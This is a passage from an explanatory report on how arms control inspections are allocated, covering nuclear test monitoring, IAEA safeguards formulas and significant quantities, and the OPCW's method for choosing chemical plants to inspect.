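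However, the network cannot always show whether a small event was a nuclear test. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China denied. National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports that the network recorded two small events 12 seconds apart that day, and that the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said the data could not settle their cause. Floyd put the network's detection threshold at an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, according to RIA Novosti's *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026), and both events were well below it. The treaty provides for on-site inspection, but only after it takes effect, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. All states are therefore monitored equally for nuclear tests, but none is yet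 subject to the inspections that could resolve a doubtful signal.

### Does symmetry explain strong inspection?

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure how strong verification is across 31 arms control agreements. The work came out of a two-day research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre, at Uppsala University in Sweden, held in April 2026, so it is best read as a first attempt. It scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on six variables:

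- the number of verification mechanisms;
- the depth of inspectors' access;
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them;
- how many phases of a weapon's life they cover;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- provisions on "national technical means", such as a state's own satellites.

The team chose weights of 2.0 each for mechanisms and access, 1.5 each for triggers and phases, and lower weights for the other two. Readers can change them in an online tool.

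High-risk treaties scored 13.97 points more than low-risk ones on average, but with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scored 18.82. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and INF at 53.74. Wan and colleagues attribute these three scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal incentive and capacity to demand rigorous checks from each other.

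The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the fourth-highest score, 48.82, which fits the explanation badly. Iran accepted inspection and limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions, while the United States and the other powers in the deal accepted no inspection. Yet the deal scored less than five points below INF. It also had several parties, although the team finds that multilateral agreements generally have weaker verification. The Antarctic Treaty fits the explanation badly for the opposite reason. It gives its leading parties identical rights to inspect any station on the continent at any time, but it scored 17.35.

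A simpler explanation, which covers more of these cases, is that strong inspection requires someone with enough leverage to insist on it and a host with a reason to accept it. Two equal rivals can each insist on inspection and accept it, as the superpowers did in 1987. With Iran, the powers had leverage because they could lift sanctions. The scores can't settle which explanation is right, because the weights favour some treaties over others. Giving more credit for independent inspectors, for instance, would probably raise the score of the Iran deal, which relied on the IAEA, and lower the scores of the treaties in which the superpowers inspected each other.

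### Equal rules and equal visits

The main objection to a single standard is that it would waste inspections. If the IAEA spread its yearly verifications evenly over the NPT's 191 parties, each would get about 16, whether it ran reprocessing plants or had no reactor at all. Mutual inspection worked for two superpowers, but it would be even worse here because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, states cannot easily coordinate hundreds of visits to one another.

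Advocates of equality reply that they want equal rules, which need not mean equal numbers of visits. Dean's ratio would have sent more inspectors to a country with more unexplained tremors, and the INF baseline inspections took place where the missiles were. The comprehensive safeguards agreements already work this way among non-weapon states, allowing more inspection where there is more plutonium. This reply answers the objection about waste, but the dispute then shifts to how the rule is written. The INF clause on lookalike missiles applied to both countries, but all the negotiators knew it was written for one particular factory.

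Diplomats have had the same difficulty with the proposed fissile material cut-off treaty. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament adopted a mandate for a treaty that would be non-discriminatory and effectively verifiable, but governments disagree about what that requires. Some want the weapon states' civil plants under the same inspection as Japan's. A cheaper version would send inspectors only to enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to the material they make after the treaty takes effect. It would apply one rule to every country, but Japan's reactors would still be inspected under its NPT agreement, while most American and Russian reactors would not be. In 2006 the United States concluded that effective verification was not achievable and proposed a draft with no international inspection. It reversed that position three years later.

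Pakistan has blocked the negotiations for a different reason. A ban on new production would not cover existing stocks, and Pakistan says India has the larger stock. Even if inspectors treated the two countries identically from the first day, India would keep its lead.

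## Inspection scaled to the nuclear material a state holds

Pakistan's dispute with India over the cut-off treaty is about how much plutonium each side holds. People who want inspection to follow nuclear material would use that same quantity to decide how many inspectors each country receives, regardless of its reputation. Japan, Britain and Pakistan would each face the same scrutiny for a tonne of separated plutonium, and a country with a few grams of uranium in a university laboratory would hardly ever see an inspector.

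Supporters of scaling inspection to nuclear material argue that the IAEA has too few inspectors to inspect every state intensively. They also argue that a government can dismiss a judgement about its intentions as biased, but would find it harder to dismiss a measurement of its material that way. They like that the burden rises and falls with a state's stock, whereas the NPT's two classes of state never change.

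The NPT exempts the nuclear-weapon states from its inspection requirement, so the IAEA has tried scaling inspections to a state's nuclear material only among the other parties. To do so, the agency had to estimate how much material a bomb requires and how long a state would need to make one.

### How much material, and how soon

INFCIRC/153, the model agreement for non-weapon states, gives no figures for a "significant quantity" of material or for timely detection. According to Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), a group of technical advisers gave the IAEA its figures in 1977, after several years of work. Cochran wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and his paper mostly attacks those figures.

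The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would still have to enrich the material further. These figures allow for material lost in processing and manufacture, and they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

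Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built the plants it needs, practised on substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. They leave out transport and final assembly. The last column gives the IAEA's timeliness goals, which are its targets for how soon it should detect a diversion. These come from an earlier edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes.

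| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in compounds or fresh fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 of depleted) | 3–12 months | One year |

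If a state can turn fresh plutonium fuel into bomb parts in three weeks, an inspector who comes once a year might arrive long after the bomb is ready. The interval between inspections should therefore be about as long as the conversion time. For most materials, the goal for this interval equals the longest conversion time or slightly exceeds it. The goal is one month for material that takes up to three weeks to convert, and one year for material that takes up to twelve months. Metal is an exception, with a goal of one month even though conversion takes about ten days at most.

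A state could take 8 kilograms at once or a few grams a day for years. Frequent visits are meant to catch a large, sudden removal. To catch a slow one, the IAEA relies on the periodic stocktake, when it compares the measured stock with the records for the whole period. The 3.2-kilogram gap at Japan's reprocessing plants is two-fifths of the 8-kilogram significant quantity.

### The ceiling on inspectors' time

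INFCIRC/153 also limits how many days inspectors may spend at each plant, using a different unit, the "effective kilogram". Under the IAEA's definition, a kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram of 90% uranium counts as 0.81 and a tonne of 4% reactor fuel as only 1.6. Natural uranium counts for a ten-thousandth of its weight, and depleted uranium and thorium for half as much. Squaring the enrichment favours civil industry, since a significant quantity of uranium in 4% fuel comes to 3 effective kilograms, while a significant quantity of plutonium comes to 8.

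Paragraphs 79 and 80 set the ceilings on routine inspection. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, and a person-year is 300 person-days.

- A site with five effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year.
- A larger reactor or sealed store gets at most a sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days.
- Any other plant handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, gets at most 30 × √E person-days. E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The ceiling can't fall below 1.5 person-years, or 450 person-days.
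- All other plants, such as those that make ordinary reactor fuel, get at most 100 person-days plus 0.4 × E.

One plant that makes plutonium fuel might handle 400 kilograms of plutonium a year, and another 10 tonnes. The smaller plant's inspection ceiling is 30 × √400, or 600 person-days, and the larger plant's is 30 × √10,000, or 3,000 person-days. The larger plant handles 25 times as much plutonium, but its ceiling is only five times as high. This allows up to 12 person-days for each of the 50 significant quantities the smaller plant handles in a year, and up to 2.4 for each of the larger plant's 1,250.

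Below 225 effective kilograms the formula gives less than 450 person-days, so the floor applies. A plant with 25 kilograms of plutonium therefore has the same ceiling as one with 200. The floor is enough for the monthly visits that the timeliness goal for fresh plutonium requires, at about 37 person-days each.

The formula would allow nearly 9,500 person-days of inspection a year at a plant where workers handled 100 tonnes of plutonium. If the same plutonium were in a sealed store, the limit would be 50, since inspectors there mostly need to check that nobody has broken the seals.

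One justification for the square root is that inspectors can catch a large theft by measuring a random sample of containers, and the sample they need grows much more slowly than the number of containers. But measurement error grows with the amount of material. Cochran estimates that recorded and measured stocks at a reprocessing plant usually differ by 0.5 to 1% of the plutonium passing through. At a pilot plant that treats 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the difference is half to one significant quantity a year. At a commercial plant ten times the size it would be five to ten, and Cochran argues that a state could hide the theft of a bomb's worth in about a month. Extra inspectors would help little, because their instruments have errors too. Any treaty that applied the formula to other things, such as data centres, would also give its largest sites the least inspection relative to their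 size.

These are ceilings, and how close the IAEA comes to them depends on whether the material is loose powder or countable items, how well the state keeps its accounts, how independent its plant operators are of its nuclear accountants, and how much it trades with other countries. So a state's conduct mattered somewhat even under the 1970s text. A state that thinks the agency is focusing too much on one plant can ask for consultations.

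The notice period also depends on the material. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants and stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice everywhere else. It may also make some routine visits, chosen at random, with no notice.

France is an example of the inspection that weapon states avoid. Under a comprehensive agreement, the ceiling on inspection would be at least 450 person-days a year at its reprocessing plant and the same at its plutonium fuel plant, or at least 900 in total. The IAEA spent 61 person-days in the whole country in 2024.

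### Are the figures too generous?

Cochran thinks the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium is about eight times too high, and so is the figure for highly enriched uranium. He bases this on his organisation's estimate that a highly skilled designer could get an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT from 1 kilogram of plutonium or 2.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

The factor of eight fits only this extreme case. By the same estimates, a low-skill designer would need 6 kilograms of plutonium or 16 of highly enriched uranium for a 20,000-tonne explosion, about the size of the first atomic bombs. Allowing for some waste, the IAEA's figures look reasonable for a country building its first weapon. They look too high for a country with expert designers or for anyone content with a small explosion, which would still be a catastrophe in a city.

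He also finds an inconsistency in how the IAEA counts low-enriched uranium. A stock of 375 kilograms enriched to 20% contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, or roughly three significant quantities. The IAEA would count the same stock as one significant quantity if it were enriched to just under 20%.

His complaint about timing is harder to answer. He accepts the IAEA's conversion time of seven to ten days for metal, because he calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. With a conversion time that short, a one-month goal makes little sense, because a state could divert metal the day after an inspection and finish the parts two or three weeks before the next one.

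The three-month goal for spent fuel has a similar weakness, since it assumes that a state still has to extract the plutonium. A state that already runs a reprocessing plant could take plutonium from the plant instead, and would need only the one to three weeks that the IAEA allows for compounds. A state without a plant could build a crude one and have it running within four to six months, then produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week later, according to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study cited by Cochran.

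More frequent visits would not solve the problem. Cochran argues that it takes longer than a month for IAEA staff to write a report, the Board to consider it and the Security Council to act. If he is right, no inspection schedule can give governments enough time to respond once a country has a stock of separated plutonium, and the only real protection is for the country not to have one. That is an argument against large civil stocks anywhere, including Japan's.

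The IAEA says these numbers are for planning. According to Cochran, the advisers offered them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for organising inspections and judging the results, and the agency accepted them on that basis. The agency still uses the same significant quantities, but its glossary has no legal status, so diverting 7 kilograms breaks a state's agreement just as diverting 9 does.

This answers a charge of legal laxity, but the numbers still have practical effects. The IAEA routinely writes an evaluation of the accounts for every plant that handles loose material and whose stock or throughput exceeds one significant quantity. A plant with less gets one only on request. Lowering the significant quantity for plutonium to 1 kilogram would bring in more plants, but it would also give inspectors a target they could not meet. At Cochran's pilot plant, where the yearly measurement gap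 is 4 to 8 kilograms, they would have to detect a theft several times smaller than that gap. The IAEA may have based its figure as much on what instruments can detect as on how much plutonium a bomb requires.

### Small quantities protocols

Since 1971 the IAEA has offered a small quantities protocol to states with little or no nuclear material. The protocol suspends many provisions of the comprehensive agreement. To qualify, a state must also have no nuclear material in a "facility", a term that covers reactors, processing plants, separate storage installations, and any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram.

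For natural uranium, the limit of one effective kilogram is 10 tonnes, which is also one significant quantity. A workshop could therefore regularly use almost enough for a bomb without counting as a facility. The state would still have to enrich that uranium before it could make a weapon, and a country with this protocol has no declared plant that could do so.

The original version, which the IAEA standardised in 1974, had a more serious defect. It suspended the state's duty to send an initial report of its nuclear material and the agency's right to check. The IAEA therefore had no means of confirming that a state held little enough material to justify the light treatment. In 2005 the Board adopted a revised text, which restores the main rules on reporting and inspection, and asked states to switch to it.

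By the end of June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency no longer draws a conclusion about states that keep the original. Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had switched to the revised version during the previous year. Saudi Arabia had given up its protocol, so the ordinary terms of its agreement now apply.

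The change is slow because each state has to agree to it by letter. Twenty years after the Board's decision, 13 governments still hadn't sent one, even though the rule should depend on a state's nuclear material rather than on its consent.

### From stocks to routes

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote its Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors should do at each type of plant, and how often, according to the amount and kind of material there. The IAEA assumed that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a bomb, so two countries with the same reactor and the same fuel got the same inspection, whatever else their industries could do.

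Iraq's undeclared sites exposed a flaw in scaling inspection to the nuclear material a state holds. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's Board asked the agency to look for omissions as well as errors in states' declarations (IAEA, 2013). The additional protocol later allowed the agency to make a new kind of finding, called the broader conclusion.

The IAEA can draw the broader conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The agency must also find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared production at declared sites or of undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country.

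A state with a broader conclusion can receive fewer inspections under what the IAEA calls "integrated safeguards". The conversion times assume that the state already has the plants to make bomb parts from diverted material. If inspectors have good reason to think there are no hidden plants, a state that diverted spent fuel would have to build them first, so the IAEA could allow longer gaps between visits. The state gives inspectors wider access and more information, and in return they visit the known plants less often.

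Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's June 2026 statement to the Board, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. At the same meeting, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the IAEA was still evaluating 63 other states with both agreements. Ukraine lacks the conclusion because wartime conditions outside its control prevent inspectors from checking some of its declared material. The conclusion therefore depends on what the IAEA can see as well as on how the state behaves.

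The agency has since developed the idea into the state-level concept, which sets inspection by looking at a country's whole nuclear industry. The IAEA (2014) justified the concept by the growing number and complexity of its tasks, and maintains that the concept works within existing legal agreements. The concept's main tool is "acquisition path analysis", in which analysts list the plausible ways a state could obtain one significant quantity of metal fit for a bomb. In one example from the glossary, the state diverts spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site.

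Under the current method, which the IAEA explained in 2025, analysts first estimate how long each route to a nuclear weapon would take, using a standard model of a secret plant that experts from member states helped to design. They group the routes by time: up to two years, two to five years, and more than five. A short route through separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium gets a higher detection goal than a long one through natural uranium. Analysts then set a target for detecting each step, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. They choose inspections that meet these targets, often covering several in one visit. For steps that a state might take in secret, they rely more on short-notice access, satellite images and trade data.

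Suppose two countries each have one power reactor and the same amount of spent fuel. The first also has a research institute with shielded rooms for radioactive work and engineers who once extracted plutonium there. The second has neither and buys its fuel abroad. Under the old criteria, inspectors would make the same visits to both. Under path analysis, the first country's quickest route might be estimated at under two years and the second's at more than five, so inspectors would check the first country's spent fuel more often.

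This departs from the principle that only nuclear material should count. Supporters can reply that it applies the principle better, because the danger of a tonne of spent fuel depends on whether anyone nearby can extract the plutonium. The IAEA also says the analysis involves no judgement about a state's intentions.

But the agency also weighs six "state-specific factors", only one of which is the country's nuclear industry and technical abilities. The others are the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn, the quality of the state's accounting, whether measures such as random short-notice inspections are practical there, the state's cooperation (which the European Union accuses Iran of withholding), and the agency's past experience in the country. Cooperation and past experience are close to reputation, although the IAEA describes all six factors as objective and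 factual. Governments have disputed whether the concept discriminates.

The refined method has so far changed the number of visits very little. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied it to 45 states, all with the broader conclusion. For almost all of them, the expected number of yearly visits and other field checks stayed the same or fell, and only a few needed a limited increase. The older rules may already have been sending inspectors to roughly the right places. But the agency also says the result was consistent with its need to stay within existing resources, so the budget may have shaped the targets. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did, because each state's plan is an internal IAEA document.

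### Where the inspections go

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (Midgley 2025, *IAEA Unveils 2024 Annual Report*). In 2025 it carried out slightly fewer verifications at slightly more places. The average of about 16 verifications for each NPT party is misleading, because 99 of the 191 states with agreements in mid-2025 had small quantities protocols and need very few visits. If all the verifications went to the other 92 states, the average would be about 33. Britain, with 37 inspections in 2024, was roughly at that average, and France received less than a third of it.

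Person-days leave out a growing part of the work, because the 1970s definition counts only days when an inspector has access to a plant, and the IAEA now does much of its checking from a distance. At seven Canadian facilities, it has authorised machine-learning software that sorts through surveillance images and saves inspectors a great deal of time. At a plutonium fuel plant that Japan is building, it plans to rely heavily on unattended instruments that send it their data. A count of person-days could make such a plant look lightly inspected even if the agency monitored it all year.

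The IAEA has not yet decided how its refined method should apply to the weapon states. The separated plutonium in Britain at the end of 2024 came to about 17,600 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each, compared with about 1,075 in Japan. A rule that followed material everywhere would start with the weapon states' stocks. Under paragraph 80, these would take little inspection time, at most 50 person-days a year for each sealed store. The weapon states' many power reactors would take far more in total, since each could also require up to 50 person-days a year.

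## Inspection scaled to the hazard of a chemical plant

The danger of a chemical plant depends largely on what its operators could make there next, whereas plutonium is dangerous wherever it is kept. A plant that makes pesticide might, with different ingredients, make a nerve agent within months. Supporters of inspection by hazard therefore want inspectors to ask which chemicals a plant handles, in what amounts, and how easily its owners could switch to making a weapon.

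Scaling inspection to hazard also has a political argument in its favor. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged class of states, so factories that make the same product in Texas and Gujarat fall under the same rules. A government can tell its chemical companies that their foreign competitors face the same requirements. West Germany and Japan had sought the same assurance for their nuclear industries.

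### Four classes of chemical

The Convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no civil use. They include weapon agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of their immediate ingredients. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest civil uses. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used in inks and can be made into mustard gas in a single step. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. One of these is phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics. A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers sites that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals.

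The Convention's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes with the treaty, sets different duties for each class. The table gives yearly amounts. The notice period for Schedule 1 comes from the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

| Class | The state must declare | Inspectors may visit | Notice | Longest visit | Visits per site a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | The state's main small-scale facility, one extra facility for protective work, and any laboratory making over 100 g | All of these | 24 hours (72 for a first visit) | As agreed for each facility | No fixed limit |
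| Schedule 2 | Sites with over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Sites with over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3 | Sites making over 30 tonnes | Sites making over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |
| Other organic chemicals | Sites making over 200 tonnes, or over 30 tonnes in one plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Sites making over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

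A state of any size may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, such as testing gas masks. Each state makes most of its supply at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. The OPCW can send inspectors there and install monitoring instruments.

The thresholds for Schedule 2 inspection apply to companies that process or consume the chemicals as well as those that make them. Activity in the three previous years counts, as does activity expected in the coming year. On their first visit, inspectors rate the site's risk from the toxicity of its chemicals, the amounts in store, its production capacity and how easily it could start making and filling weapons. The OPCW considers that rating when deciding how often to return.

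Schedule 3 sites and other organic plants share an annual cap per country, set at three visits plus 5% of the country's declared sites in those two classes, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 such sites can receive five visits a year, or one for every eight sites. The cap reaches 20 at 340 sites, or one visit for every 17. A country with 1,000 sites can still receive at most 20, or one for every 50. Like the IAEA's square-root formula, the cap allows the largest industries the least inspection relative to their size.

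### One weedkiller plant, from declaration to draw

A company that makes 500 tonnes a year of an unscheduled weedkiller containing phosphorus falls under a lower declaration threshold than makers of most other unscheduled chemicals. The Annex sets this lower threshold because some chemical weapons contain the same elements as these products. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Each government has a national authority that collects the information for declarations from companies. Britain's collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the energy department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

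The national authority must update its list of sites in the first 90 days of each year. The entry for the weedkiller site gives its owner, address, main activities, number of plants and output range, which is 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

Because the site makes more than 200 tonnes, it goes into the draw for inspection. The method, which OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) sets out, begins by giving each site a relevance score. The score is essentially the product of five factors:

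- The number of plants on the site that make organic chemicals.
- Output, which counts 3 for sites making 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 for smaller or larger ones.
- Chemistry, which counts 7 if any plant there makes a chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise.
- Product group, which counts 1, 3 or 7, with pesticides and medicines in the top group.
- Time since the last visit, which counts 1 after ten years or more and a tenth for each year before that.

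The very largest sites probably score low on output because they tend to make a single bulk product with equipment that is hard to convert. The weedkiller site scores 7 for both its chemistry and its product.

The OPCW then ranks each country's uninspected sites and splits them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form Pool A, the middle thirds Pool B and the bottom thirds Pool C. In 2021 the median scores in the three pools were 47, 9 and 1, according to OPCW (2022). Pool A gets 85% of the visits to uninspected sites, Pool B 10% and Pool C 5%. The OPCW reserves a share of all visits for sites it has already inspected, which was 5% until 2011 and later rose to 20%, according to a set of OPCW slides. With 20% reserved, roughly 70% of all visits go to Pool A.

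Within each pool, a country's chance of a visit depends on two sets of points. Its geographical points are 1 plus half the square root of the number of its sites in the pool. Its technical points are 1 plus half the square root of the sum of those sites' scores. The OPCW turns each into a share of the world total and averages the two shares.

Suppose only two countries had sites in Pool A, one with 4 and the other with 100, and every site scored 47. The country with 100 sites would have 6 geographical points and about 35 technical points, while the country with 4 would have 2 and about 8. The country with 100 sites would receive about 78% of the visits, but each site in the other country would be about seven times as likely to be visited.

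In principle, a higher score also raises a site's chance of inspection within its pool. OPCW (2023) found no significant effect of score within pools for inspections from 2020 to 2022, so nearly all the targeting comes from how sites are sorted into pools.

### A method that governments never quite agreed

OPCW inspectors could start visiting these other plants on 29 April 2000, according to the US government's Federal Register (1999). The Annex required the OPCW to choose sites at random, weighted by a fair geographical spread, what it knew about each site, and proposals from the parties. The parties were to agree later on how such proposals would work. Initially, the OPCW drew a country, then a site within it.

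Switzerland and the United States proposed a formula that would combine all three weights. A 2004 American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks describes a workshop where an American expert explained the mathematics to delegates. Most of the diplomats had no technical training, and their difficulty following the formula had slowed its acceptance. According to the cable, the workshop helped them understand it, but the political disagreements remained.

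In 2007 the OPCW's Director-General, on his own initiative, introduced a simpler method that drew sites in one step. A review conference in 2008 called for more visits to the sites that mattered most, and the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, repeated the call in 2010. In 2011 two ambassadors who had led talks among the parties recommended the three pools, partly because companies would not have to report anything more. The OPCW has used the pools since January 2012.

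The method still takes no account of the parties' own proposals, so the OPCW describes it as an interim measure. That label lets governments that dislike the method say they never accepted it permanently, while the inspections continue.

### Inside the plant

When the draw picks the weedkiller site, the OPCW must give the government at least 120 hours' notice. The visit opens with a briefing of up to three hours about limits on access and the protection of confidential information, according to a guide from India's National Authority for the CWC. The inspectors then have 24 hours unless both sides agree to more. They aim in particular to confirm that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples, but they need the government's agreement to send one to an outside laboratory or to see records.

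Inspectors have stronger rights at a Schedule 2 site. The company must give them the records they need to check that nobody has diverted the chemical, and they routinely take samples and can stay for four days.

The rules of managed access follow the same pattern. At the weedkiller site, the government may manage access even to the plant the inspectors came to see. At a Schedule 2 site, managed access applies only to other parts of the site, and only if the OPCW and the government have no agreement for that facility. Under managed access, the government may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms or buildings instead of seeing all of them. This protects the company's recipes and still lets the inspectors decide where to look.

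Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave the OPCW. A government can reject an inspector by name, but once it has notice of a visit, it cannot remove anyone from the team assigned to that visit. Any party can ask the OPCW where another country's declared plants are and which scheduled chemicals they handle. The OPCW doesn't have to pass on current output or capacity, the information a competitor would most like to have.

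The OPCW pays for industry inspections from its general budget, to which richer countries contribute more, so a country with many plants does not pay for its own inspections. States that had chemical weapons, however, normally paid for inspectors to watch the weapons' destruction. An inspected company still bears the cost of staff time and any interruption to its work. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires firms to report these costs to the Commerce Department. A visit takes about as much preparation at a small firm as at a large one, so it probably costs the small firm more relative to its sales.

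### Do the least dangerous plants take too many visits?

Most industry inspections now go to the fourth class. The OPCW budgeted for 127 visits to such plants in 2011 and selected 169 for 2019, according to OPCW (2020). Figures from India's National Authority for the CWC show the balance in one country with a large chemical industry:

| Year | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic plants | Total |
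|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 25 |
| 2017 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 19 | 25 |
| 2023 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 22 |
| All years to June 2024 | 15 | 100 | 51 | 217 | 383 |

Some governments, mostly in developing countries, say the distribution of inspections reverses the Convention's own ranking of danger. Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, yet 57% of inspections in India have been at plants that make no scheduled chemicals. They also say that the increase in inspections falls on countries still building up their chemical industries.

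The selection method gives the second complaint some support, since a site in a country with few plants is more likely to receive a visit than a similar site in a country with many. The country cap can widen this difference. OPCW (2015) reported that the draw had reached the cap in some years and that the surplus visits had gone to other countries.

But some developing countries benefit from the cap. India received 20 visits under it in both 2014 and 2017, so it must have declared at least 340 sites, and it could have declared many more without receiving another visit. Countries with a moderate number of sites receive roughly similar numbers of visits. In 2016, those with between 75 and 132 sites received five to seven each, according to OPCW (2017).

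Governments on the other side reply that the schedules rank chemicals rather than the plants inspectors have to judge. A large phosgene plant often serves one purpose for decades. A plant that makes pesticides or drug ingredients in batches may change products several times a year, and its equipment already has to withstand corrosive ingredients. The batch plant would be more useful to a state that wanted nerve agent without building an obvious weapons factory. The Annex already requires inspectors of Schedule 2 sites to consider how easily a site could be converted.

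There are also far more of these plants. According to Sengupta (2018), the OPCW inspected 521 of more than 4,560 eligible sites in the fourth class, or about one in nine, between April 2000 and December 2007. At the 2019 rate, and with no repeat visits, inspectors would need 27 years to cover 4,560 sites.

Both sides have a point, because the class is too broad and includes both the weedkiller plant and factories that make simple solvents. The pools were meant to separate them, but they do so only within each country. A country with only solvent plants still has a third of them placed in Pool A, while a country with only flexible pesticide plants has a third placed in Pool C, where a visit is unlikely.

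Ranking all the world's sites on a single list would direct inspectors to riskier plants. It would also send more inspectors to countries that specialise in pesticides and medicines, probably including India, and fewer to countries with simpler industries. Governments that want fewer visits to harmless plants might like that no better than the present method, which is a compromise between hazard and geographical fairness. The OPCW judged that in 2019 it had "just about" met its goals for geographical balance.

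The number of visits may matter less than their quality. Five days' notice gives a company plenty of time to clean a reactor, and an inspector who stays for one day has little chance of finding what the company removed. If flexible plants are the most likely to be misused, it makes little sense to give them more warning than Schedule 2 sites and let inspectors see less.

### Why no government has asked for a challenge inspection

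Routine inspections are limited to declared sites. Governments can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in the territory of a party they accuse, but none has ever done so.

The procedure, as written, is fast. A government sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, naming the site and explaining its suspicion. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. It can propose a wider boundary than the one requested, but it must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. The team may not include nationals of either country, though the accusing government can send an observer.

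The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so a powerful country would find it hard to protect an ally by procedure alone. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari nevertheless argue that governments have not used their right to request an inspection when a great power supported the suspected violator. If they are right, governments must fear what that power would do outside the OPCW, such as cutting trade or withholding support on other matters. This cannot fully explain why the right has gone unused, because some suspected governments have had no such protector.

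The risks of requesting an inspection deter governments from doing so. A government has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or show how good its satellites are. It also has to be confident that the evidence will still be there when inspectors arrive. The host may have two days between learning the location and the inspectors' arrival at the boundary, and can then use managed access to limit what they see inside. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it, and the accuser will have more trouble convincing others of its next suspicion.

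Instead of making a formal challenge, governments can ask another party to clarify its declaration, or they can support visits that the OPCW arranges with the host. OPCW (2026) found that at least two sites in Syria may have needed to be declared. OPCW staff have visited 20 locations there since March 2025 without any party making a formal challenge.

The parties still want the option of a challenge inspection. At their first review conference, they asked the OPCW to stay ready for one and to report any problems. Its Director-General was still updating the Council on this in July 2025, in OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Readiness may deter some violations, since a government always has to consider that another party might request an inspection. But this deterrence leaves no record, and it weakens with each year that a government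 has grounds for a challenge and doesn't make one.

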